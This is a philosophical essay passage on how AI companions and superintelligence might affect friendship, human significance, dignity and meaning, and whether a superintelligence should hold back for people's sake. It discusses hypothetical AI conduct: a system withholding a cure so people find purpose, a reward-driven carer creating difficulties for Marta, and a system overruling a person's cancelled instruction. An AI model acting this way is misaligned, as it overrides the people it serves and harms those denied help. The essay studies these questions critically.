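### Whether someone better could replace a friend

Most people are better known to their families than to the public, so losing their place in the family might hurt them more than losing public standing. Suppose Marta's friend Ines likes her because she is funny, loyal and a good listener. An AI companion could be funnier, would never forget a birthday, and could listen at three in the morning. If people love their friends for such qualities, Ines seems to have a good reason to replace Marta with the companion.

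Philosophers call this the trading-up problem, and few of them think Ines should make the exchange. Frankfurt argued that love isn't a response to a person's value. A baby, for example, is precious to its parents because they love it. Niko Kolodny argued in 2003 that the reason for love is the relationship itself. Ines has a reason to love Marta because they have been friends for twenty years, and she has no such history with a better listener she meets today. Kolodny's account also allows qualities to matter, since Ines might be right to end the friendship if Marta became cruel.

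Grief shows that love attaches to a particular, irreplaceable person. Ghostbots, programs that imitate someone who has died, make a good test of this. A widow might have one that talks exactly as her husband did and remembers everything he ever told her. If she had loved only his qualities, it should end her grief, but she would probably say that it was very like him and that she missed him. Tonelli (2026), in *AI and the Changing Horizon of Human Meaning*, worries that people will treat grief as merely a symptom to get rid of and overlook its role in a person's life.

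Like Bostrom's case of the robot parent, this argument protects only relationships that already exist, and an AI companion can build up a history too. A boy who has talked to one every day since he was four has twelve years of shared jokes with it by sixteen. Whether he has a relationship of the kind Kolodny means depends on whether there is anyone on the other side. If not, he is mistaken about something very important to him. If there is, he may have as much reason to be loyal to the companion as Ines has to be loyal to Marta.

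A person can also be irreplaceable without being needed. Marta's father used to mend her bicycle and explain her tax form. The system does these things now, but Marta loves him as much as before and wants to see him, not a substitute. Still, a visit just to see him is easier to put off than one to get a bicycle fixed. Families probably see a good deal of each other because someone needs something, so they could drift apart without loving each other any less.

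Marta could not prevent this by refusing to have an AI companion herself. Suppose ten friends each spend an hour a week with her, and all cut the time they spend with other people by 60 per cent because they enjoy their AI companions more. Marta then has four hours of company a week instead of ten.

The choice may not be a mistake for all ten. A lonely man with no friends might gain a lot from a companion, and some human friendships are bad. Tonelli asks what people who choose an AI-generated friend fear in refusals and disappointments. Part of the answer may be that refusals are simply unpleasant. But Marta's company means something to Ines partly because Marta could have gone elsewhere that evening. A companion designed to say yes to Ines can't choose her in that way. Engineers could make it say no now and then, but if they did this to please her, she would still learn nothing about herself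 when it said yes.

### Kahane on significance

The effect of losing humanity's position as the most capable kind of mind is harder to assess, because people could lose it without any change in their daily lives. The Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane's account of significance helps, although he developed it to address the worry that people are insignificant because the universe is so large.

Kahane distinguishes how valuable something is from how important it is. According to a 2016 post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, whether something is good or bad depends largely on the thing itself, but its importance depends on what else exists. The size of the universe therefore doesn't make us less important, because empty space and burning gas have no value to compete with ours. If there is no other life of value, almost everything valuable in the universe is on Earth, and Kahane concludes that humanity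 may be immensely important. If the universe is full of splendid civilisations, humanity is much less important.

Suppose, for illustration, that all human lives together are worth 100 units and nothing else has any value. If people then build superintelligent minds whose existence is worth 9,900 units, humanity's share of all value falls from 100 per cent to 1 per cent. On Kahane's account, people would really have become less significant, even though their lives would be worth as much as before.

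Whether superintelligent machines would make people less important depends on whether the machines' existence is valuable in its own right. An essay from the University of Colorado Boulder (2023) argues that "conscious life is the source of all mattering", and on that view a superintelligence that felt nothing would not make people less important, however capable it was. Some people think importance requires causal impact. If they are right, an unconscious machine that ran the world would make people less important. Kahane, in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, finds this view plausible at first but argues that importance doesn't require such impact.

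If importance is the difference something makes to overall value, humanity would still be important, because the machines would not exist without it. The generation that built them could be the most important in history. This would be little comfort to Marta's grandchildren, whose own contribution would be tiny.

Even if human lives do become less significant, it is not obvious that anyone has to mind. John Danaher, in IEET's *Are we cosmically insignificant?*, holds that the vastness of the universe doesn't reduce a thing's intrinsic value. The same applies to a universe full of great minds. Marta's visit to her father in hospital is worth as much as ever, and her reason to go depends on that worth, not on its share of all the value in the universe. That share starts to matter when people and machines compete for the same land or energy, because someone might then argue that the minds with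 more value should get it.

According to Aeon's *Just a recent blip in the cosmos, are humans insignificant?* (2017), Williams thought things have value only because someone values them, so there is no cosmic significance to gain or lose. Kahane disagrees. In an abstract reprinted in Secular Frontier's *Kahane on Cosmic Insignificance*, he argues that it is a mistake to treat worries about insignificance as confused worries about whether values are objective. This seems right, since a person can feel small next to something greater without a theory of value. If Williams is right, human lives will still matter to humans whatever else exists, but they may not matter to anything more powerful.

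### Worth that doesn't depend on ability

People have often said that humans matter more than cattle because humans can reason. That explanation becomes dangerous once something reasons far better than humans do. In 1755 Immanuel Kant speculated that the inhabitants of Saturn might look on Isaac Newton as people look on an ape. About ten years later, he admitted in a private note that he had once despised common people because they knew nothing, until he read Rousseau and learned to honour human beings.

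Kant's mature view, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), is that everything has either a price, in which case an equivalent can replace it, or a dignity, which has no equivalent. People have dignity because they can govern themselves by moral reasons, and so does any other being that can do this. On this view, reasoning faster doesn't give a being more dignity, so a superintelligence that had dignity would have the same dignity as Marta. The philosopher David Velleman uses the same idea to explain why we can't replace someone we love with someone better. He argues that loving a person means appreciating a worth that doesn't allow comparisons.

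Sceptics ask why greater ability should raise moral status only up to a threshold. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that since sentient animals have a higher moral status than stones, and persons have a higher one than animals, there may be a further status above persons that people can't imagine. Allen Buchanan replies that the equality of persons rests on the capacity to give and respond to reasons, and that having more of this capacity doesn't make someone more of a person. This fits current attitudes, since people don't generally think a brilliant judge has more human rights than a slow-witted one. But the difference in ability between two judges is very small compared with the difference between persons and the beings Agar has in mind.

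Kant's view also has trouble with people who can't govern themselves by moral reasons, such as newborn babies, but the religious version doesn't. In *Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI from January 2025, two Vatican departments warn that if people equate human intelligence too closely with AI, they may come to value each other for the work they can do. The departments say that a person's worth depends on her having been created in the image of God, not on skills, achievements or success, so it remains intact in an unborn child, an unconscious patient or an old person who is suffering. Pope Leo XIV has since devoted an encyclical, a letter of high authority, to safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended industrial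 workers. The date suggests that he sees AI as a comparable challenge.

The religious version will persuade only those who believe in God, but believers also provide some evidence that people can live with not being the most capable minds in existence. Christians, Jews and Muslims have believed for many centuries in angels and an all-knowing God, and this doesn't seem to have made them feel worthless. The comparison is limited, however, because angels didn't take over people's jobs, as a superintelligent system could.

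Both versions protect only one kind of standing. In 1977 the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished the respect we owe everyone as a person from the respect we give someone for doing something well. Dignity guarantees Marta the first kind. Lee Sedol lost none of that kind when he lost to AlphaGo, but telling him so after the match would probably not have helped. He had lost some of the second kind, at least in his own eyes, and people need other people and a shared activity to earn it.

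### *Obsolescence without hostility*

In *Obsolescence without hostility*, published in *AI & Society*, Ankit Mishra (2026) argues that advanced AI could erode the social conditions in which people have earned such respect, even if it never harmed or coerced anyone. Scarcity forced people to take part in common life, he argues, which gave them roles, and those roles brought recognition and purpose. If machines make people's contributions unnecessary, scarcity no longer forces them to take part, and their roles, recognition and purpose weaken. Mishra argues that private choice isn't enough for meaning, which also requires that people differ from one another in ways that count and that outcomes really depend on what they do. This is his reply to existentialists, who might tell Marta to create her own meaning.

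Ankit Mishra thinks the main cause would be uniformity. Anyone in Marta's county could once recognise her bridges by their low arches, while her rival in the next valley built high ones. Now every town asks for the best design, which for a given river is usually the same whoever asks. Low arches disappeared without a ban because they lost every comparison, and the difference between Marta and her rival stopped mattering. Mishra calls the end point "extinction by success", a slightly misleading name, since nobody dies. He presents the argument as conditional and very long-term.

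The history of the Crow supports the claim that people can't keep a role meaningful by private choice alone. No warrior could preserve the coup-stick's meaning by himself, because it depended on enemies, allies and people who told the story afterwards. But roles that grew out of scarcity may outlast it. Nobody needs Go to survive, yet its players have roles and rivals and win recognition.

The argument about uniformity is convincing for bridges, where nearly everyone wants the same things, but weaker where people want different things. The best birthday party for Ben isn't the best one for Ines, and a system that served them both well would make the two parties less alike. Some outcomes also inherently depend on particular people. Only Ines can forgive Marta for insulting her, though a machine may be able to predict whether she will.

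## Whether a superintelligence should hold back for people's sake

A superintelligence that took over most of what people used to do because it does these things better could also stop doing them. If it refused to design any more bridges, for example, bridge engineers would have their profession back. Some writers think a superintelligence that cared about people would leave them real problems to solve and real decisions to make.

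### Yudkowsky and the Culture

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is best known for warning that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In 2008 and 2009 he also wrote Fun Theory, a series of essays about what a future would have to be like for people to want to live in it. In his summary of the series, *31 Laws of Fun*, he points out that making a video game easier doesn't always improve it, and he thinks the same is true of a life. He would remove drudgery to make room for better challenges rather than for leisure.

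Yudkowsky's main example of what to avoid is the Culture, a civilisation in the novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. The Culture is rich and mostly happy, and its people live for about four hundred years. Superintelligent machines called Minds run its ships and cities, and anyone who wants something asks a Mind for it. Yudkowsky thinks the problem is that the Minds exist at all, however kind they are. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who lets four children help him defeat a witch when he doesn't need their help. Like those children, the people of the Culture are no longer the main characters in their own story.

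Banks wrote that the Culture's good works were the only justification for its comfortable life. Yudkowsky replies that the Minds could do the good works better and faster, and that people who live to rescue others will eventually run out of victims. He thinks either people have to change so that they don't mind being unnecessary, or somebody has to "keep the gods way off their playing field". He prefers the second option, at least for people now alive, but would let them grow more intelligent until they became something like Minds themselves. This could recreate the problem, because someone would want to grow much faster than everyone else and would then overshadow them.

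### Better rules instead of help

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence might help people much as the legal principle that courts should follow earlier decisions does. That principle is meant to make the law predictable, so that people can plan their own lives around it.

Direct help can weaken people by making them stop trying. It can also break the connection between what they do and what happens to them. Suppose an AI wants a woman to end the year with at least $1,000,000, correctly predicts that she will earn $999,750, and gives her the missing $250. Her work made no difference to whether she reached $1,000,000, because the AI would have given her the whole amount if it had predicted that she would do nothing. If another AI gave her a flat million whatever it expected her to earn, her earnings would still add to her total.

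| What she earns | Total if the AI tops up her earnings | Total if the AI gives a flat million |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The flat million-dollar gift is far larger, but Yudkowsky thinks it interferes with her life less, because every dollar she earns still adds to her total. He adds that if an AI gave her the million so that she would end up with exactly $1,999,750, it would be steering her as firmly as the AI that tops up her earnings. So whether she runs her own life depends partly on why the AI acts, and she would find that very hard to check.

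Yudkowsky's tentative solution is a world with better rules. People learn how gravity works and use it, rather than praying for it to spare their aeroplane, because they know it doesn't adapt to individuals. A superintelligence could improve the conditions under which everyone lives, in ways stable and simple enough for people to plan around, and otherwise leave them alone. For example, touching a hot stove might still cause a painful blister, but nobody would spend the rest of their life in a wheelchair because they looked away for two seconds. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he pictures such an AI fading into the background and finally vanishing when people no longer need it. He adds that he mustn't program this preference directly into an AI.

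Under such rules, Marta would design bridges again, and the town would depend on her. If one of them fell, nobody on it would die, but the town would have no crossing for a year. This would restore much of what she has lost. It's less clear that the rules could work like gravity. Gravity acts on spines and stones alike, but a rule that accidents never paralyse anyone would have to apply specially to spines. Something would have to watch every staircase and step in at the right moment, and it would seem more like a guardian than a law of nature.

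### Whether the challenges would feel staged

Suppose the system stays but agrees to hold back, so Marta designs her bridge while everyone knows the system could produce a better one in a second. Yudkowsky argues that offering people a way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even if they never take it. For the people who have to deal with it, a problem that the system left unsolved on purpose is rather like a game they may never have agreed to play.

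The system could pretend that it wouldn't help, then help anyway when things got bad. Yudkowsky says this didn't work well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who ran the US central bank. He presumably means that investors take bigger risks if they expect a rescue, whatever officials have told them. He grants that a superintelligence might be a better liar. His main objection is that people can want to actually steer their own lives, not just believe that they do.

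Help could also be available but hard to get. Yudkowsky suggests that more dangerous options should have locks that are harder to open, so that by the time people can open them, they know what they are doing. Help could work the same way. If the town had to try for five years before the system would design a bridge for it, Marta's efforts would matter during those years.

A father can let his daughter struggle with fractions he could do in his head, and nobody would call her homework a sham, because she will need fractions some day when he isn't there. People who expect to live beside a superintelligence for ever have no such day to prepare for. They would have one if the system were going to vanish, so its disappearance in Yudkowsky's picture matters more than it may seem to.

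Only a refusal that nobody could reverse would remove the feeling completely, but it would also apply to people in serious trouble.

### What restraint would cost the sick

Suppose a disease kills 240,000 people a year (the numbers here are invented). People working alone would find a cure in ten years, and the system could cure it today. If the system holds back so that people can make the discovery, 2.4 million people will die in the meantime. If each would otherwise have lived another 25 years, they lose 60 million years of life in total. Suppose 20,000 scientists work on the disease and find the work deeply meaningful. Other people then lose 3,000 years of life for each scientist. Even if ten million others feel needed because they nurse the patients or raise money, about six years of life are lost for each of them.

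If a superintelligence withheld a cure to give people a purpose, the patients who died would mostly not be the people who benefited. They would lose whatever meaning the rest of their lives would have had, so anyone who cares about meaning has a strong reason to save them. Withholding the cure doesn't respect their autonomy either, since they want it. This is harder to justify than paternalism, which interferes with people for their own good, because it sacrifices the patients for the sake of others.

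The system that runs Marta's hospital is more like a lifeguard on duty than a stranger on the beach. Letting someone die may not be as bad as killing them when a stranger does it, but it is as bad when the lifeguard does.

As a compromise, the system could give scientists hints. Fewer people would die than if it held back entirely, but the scientists might still need two years to find the cure. In that time 480,000 people would die, and another 20,000 would die with each further month of delay. A better compromise would be for the system to cure everyone today without explaining how. Yudkowsky thinks that telling people truths they haven't yet worked out doesn't always help them, and the scientists could spend ten years working out the explanation while nobody died. But they would depend more on the system, because until they succeeded, nobody could check the cure or make it without the system's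 help.

Yudkowsky writes that if he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care how it happened or whether he or the AI did it. He wants a superintelligence to hold back only from deciding how people's own lives go, so uncured disease is an objection to a cruder proposal than his. But it is hard to separate people's control over their own lives from its effects on others. A man whose decisions ruin his business is steering his own life, but his children may lose their home as a result.

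### Hick's defence of a God who permits hardship

Religious philosophers have long had to explain why a being that could help doesn't. In *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), the British philosopher John Hick argued that God made people unfinished and put them in a world where they could develop. He thought that virtues people form by facing difficulties are worth more than virtues they have from the start. In a world without pain, knives would have to go soft before they cut anyone, and climbers who fell would have to float down. Nobody could be brave there, or generous to someone in need. Natural laws would also have to change constantly to keep people safe, so nobody could learn how nature worked. Yudkowsky also wants stable rules that people can learn, though he has no religious aim.

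The standard objection is that there is much more suffering than people need to develop character. Illness leaves some people more patient and others bitter, and a baby who dies of an illness has no time to develop a character. The philosopher William Rowe gave the example of a fawn that is burned in a forest fire and suffers for days without anyone ever knowing. People also don't seem to want back the hardships they have got rid of, such as smallpox, which doctors eradicated in the 1970s.

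Hick accepted that much suffering looks useless. He replied that people continue to develop after death, so even the baby's life can turn out well, but an AI could not count on that. He also argued that hardship has to look unfair, because if everyone could see that each misfortune did its victim just the right amount of good, nobody would feel sorry for the victim or hurry to help.

Hick's point about unfair hardship raises a serious problem for a superintelligence. If people knew that it left them only as much hardship as was good for them, they would see every setback as a prepared lesson, and their challenges would feel staged. To make the challenges feel real, the system would have to allow some suffering that did nobody any good. Yudkowsky's proportionate penalties reduce this problem, because they let failure matter without ruining anyone. But if failure led only to harms like blisters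 or a missing bridge, people would have few occasions for the courage that Hick had in mind.

### Who would decide which problems to leave

If the system chose which problems people solved, the result would be close to what Yudkowsky set out to avoid. He writes that people shouldn't be the pawns of more powerful gods. Some readers think the people in Banks's Culture novels are such pawns. *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* describes them as a manipulated population, and argues that most of the novels hide this by telling the story from the viewpoint of the Culture's members. An essay in The New Atlantis points out that Banks called the Culture "nice" but filled his stories with hidden cruelties, and gave the Culture a language that trains people in correct opinions.

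A vote would give people more control, but the majority could use it to treat a minority very badly. If one person in a hundred has the disease, the other ninety-nine could vote to keep it as an interesting problem. A town could prevent this by giving a veto to anyone a problem might seriously harm. The patients would then veto keeping the disease. Parents might also veto leaving the bridges to Marta, unless the system first made them safe to fall off. The remaining problems would be ones nobody minded much, and solving them would restore only some of the feeling of being needed. That might still be enough for Marta, if her neighbours would rather wait a year for her bridge than have the system's tomorrow.

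### AI as a caregiver

Brian Christian, whose work on caregiving influenced Rousse, offers a model in which the system stays involved in people's lives. His *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (2025) describes how methods of training AI have gradually come to resemble care. In basic reinforcement learning, a person writes down what earns the machine points. With later methods, the machine infers what someone wants from what she does, or learns from people's choices between two of its answers.

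Caring for someone takes more than adopting their goals, since a parent often has to refuse what a child asks for. Christian uses E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909) as a warning. Its Machine feeds, houses and entertains everyone, but has babies destroyed if they seem likely to grow too strong for the life it provides. Christian concludes that a carer must accept people as they are, and he pairs acceptance with empowerment. A column by APS, an association of psychologists, makes the related point that teachers and therapists have to help people form their own goals.

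AI researchers have a measure, also called empowerment, of how much a person's actions can affect what happens. If each action has only one possible outcome, her empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes she can bring about. The woman whose earnings the AI tops up always ends with $1,000,000 in the table, so she has log₂ 1 = 0 bits of control over her total. With the flat gift she can reach three different totals, which gives her log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The measure captures Yudkowsky's point, but it counts trivial outcomes as much as important ones, so Raz's man in the pit would score quite well if he could choose among enough places to scratch.

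A carer rewarded for people's progress could also go wrong. Christian describes a girl who, after her father praised her for sweeping up crumbs, tipped them back onto the floor to sweep them up again. An AI rewarded whenever Marta overcame a difficulty would have a reason to keep creating difficulties for her.

A superintelligence that acted as a good carer would help most by keeping people's judgement and skill from weakening. It could ask Marta what she thought before giving its own opinion, and help her less as she improved. It would do little to satisfy her wish to be needed. Gopnik, Levi and Ugolnik (2025) describe care as inherently asymmetrical, because the carer has resources that the other person lacks. Children outgrow this asymmetry, but people would remain less capable than a superintelligence and subject to its power, however well it cared for them.

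### Limits that people choose for themselves

Marta could also decide for herself when the system should hold back. In *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), researchers from universities and AI companies propose systems that actively support human flourishing as well as avoiding harm. They compare this with how psychologists began to study what makes lives go well after decades of studying mental illness. They warn that a system could become paternalistic if it pushed everyone towards the same values, so they want its aims to be "user-authored". They call it consented guidance when a person authorises a system to hold her to her own long-term goals, and technocratic imposition when somebody else sets the goals.

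For example, Marta could tell the system not to translate anything for her until she had spent half an hour trying to read it in Portuguese. If she learned more slowly as a result, nobody else would suffer. She would also keep authority over her own life, because nobody else would have decided which problems she faced.

Laukkonen and colleagues' proposal works less well against the staged-challenge problem, because she could cancel the instruction whenever she got tired. She could ask the system to ignore any cancellation for a year, but then it would be overruling her after she had changed her mind. The proposal also depends on her aims being her own, and a system that talks to her every day could influence what she asks for. An instruction that applies only to her also can't make her useful to the town.

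### Tools instead of agents

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI built in an economy devoted to endless growth will probably not serve human well-being. It proposes treating AI as a commons and favouring "tool-like autonomy-enhancing systems" over agents, which can pursue goals without a person directing each step. It also proposes replacing optimising with satisficing, which means aiming for enough instead of as much as possible.

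A tool that waits for instructions leaves people in charge of what to do with it. This mainly protects collective control, and it should make domination by a machine much less likely, though whoever owned the best tools could still dominate everyone else. It does less to protect work and achievement, because a tool can still take over people's work. The machine that took over Helena's diagnoses did only one job and had no plans of its own. People can also lose skills by relying on a tool, as engineers did with calculators.

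A satisficing system, which stops once an outcome is good enough, leaves people in control only of what happens above the minimum it guarantees. The AI that topped up the woman's earnings was satisficing. Its goal was for her to have at least a million dollars, so if she earned less than that, her work did not affect her total. If she had been able to earn $1,200,000, it would not have intervened. How much the remaining control matters to people depends on how high the minimum is.

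### Places with less AI

A society could also set aside regions where the system did much less, and let people choose whether to live there. The Amish, who decide as communities which technologies to accept, are a partial precedent. Marta might move to a valley where people built their own bridges and treated most of their own illnesses. Her neighbours would need her again, and she would have a recognised role. Of the alternatives, this one does the most to give people roles and a feeling of being needed, and adults who moved there would have accepted the risks.

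Suppose a superintelligent system stayed out of one valley so that people could choose to live there without its help. Their children wouldn't have made that choice. If a boy in the valley got leukaemia, his parents could take him across the border, where the system would cure him by the evening. If they refused, most people would want the system to fetch him. Either way, the people of the valley would know that help was close, so their struggles would still feel partly staged. They also couldn't fully recover discovery, since someone who proved a theorem there might know that the system had proved it years ago. And the valley would be free only as long as the system, or whoever controlled it, respected the border.

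### Not building it

Carers, self-imposed limits and protected valleys all depend on a system that could stop holding back. Some people conclude that the only way to protect meaning and autonomy is not to build it. Then nobody would wonder whether the system could easily solve the problem they were working on, or have to decide which problems it should leave to people. Sparrow reaches a similar conclusion from his argument about domination.

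Yampolskiy, who helped introduce the idea of i-risk, wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence, mainly because he thinks nobody could control it. He said so in a September 2026 interview with the podcast The Great Simplification, and added that a pause would not be enough. He was much less worried about meaning. He said people could socialise, go fishing or explore virtual worlds, and he didn't think they would be bored.

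To reduce the deaths a ban would cause, Yampolskiy proposes building narrow tools instead, such as a system that only folds proteins, which people would use to cure diseases. If tools like this could cure the disease that kills 240,000 people a year in four years instead of ten, 960,000 people would die under the ban who would have lived if a superintelligence had cured it at once. That's far fewer than 2.4 million, but narrow tools might not be able to cure some diseases, and people would go on dying of those for much longer. The calculation also assumes that the superintelligence would do what people wanted. Yampolskiy denies this, and if he is right, the ban wouldn't deprive people of a cure.

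A ban would affect the sick much as a system that holds back would, though nobody would be withholding a finished cure. A ban also protects meaning less fully than it protects control. Narrow tools could still take over many jobs and discoveries, and governments would need some power to check that nobody was secretly building anything more general. But people could lift a ban if they later found a safe way to proceed, whereas they might be unable to remove a superintelligence once they built it. This is a good reason to wait, but a much stronger one for healthy people than for someone like Marta's father. Without the system, doctors would probably have found his cancer only when he began to feel ill.
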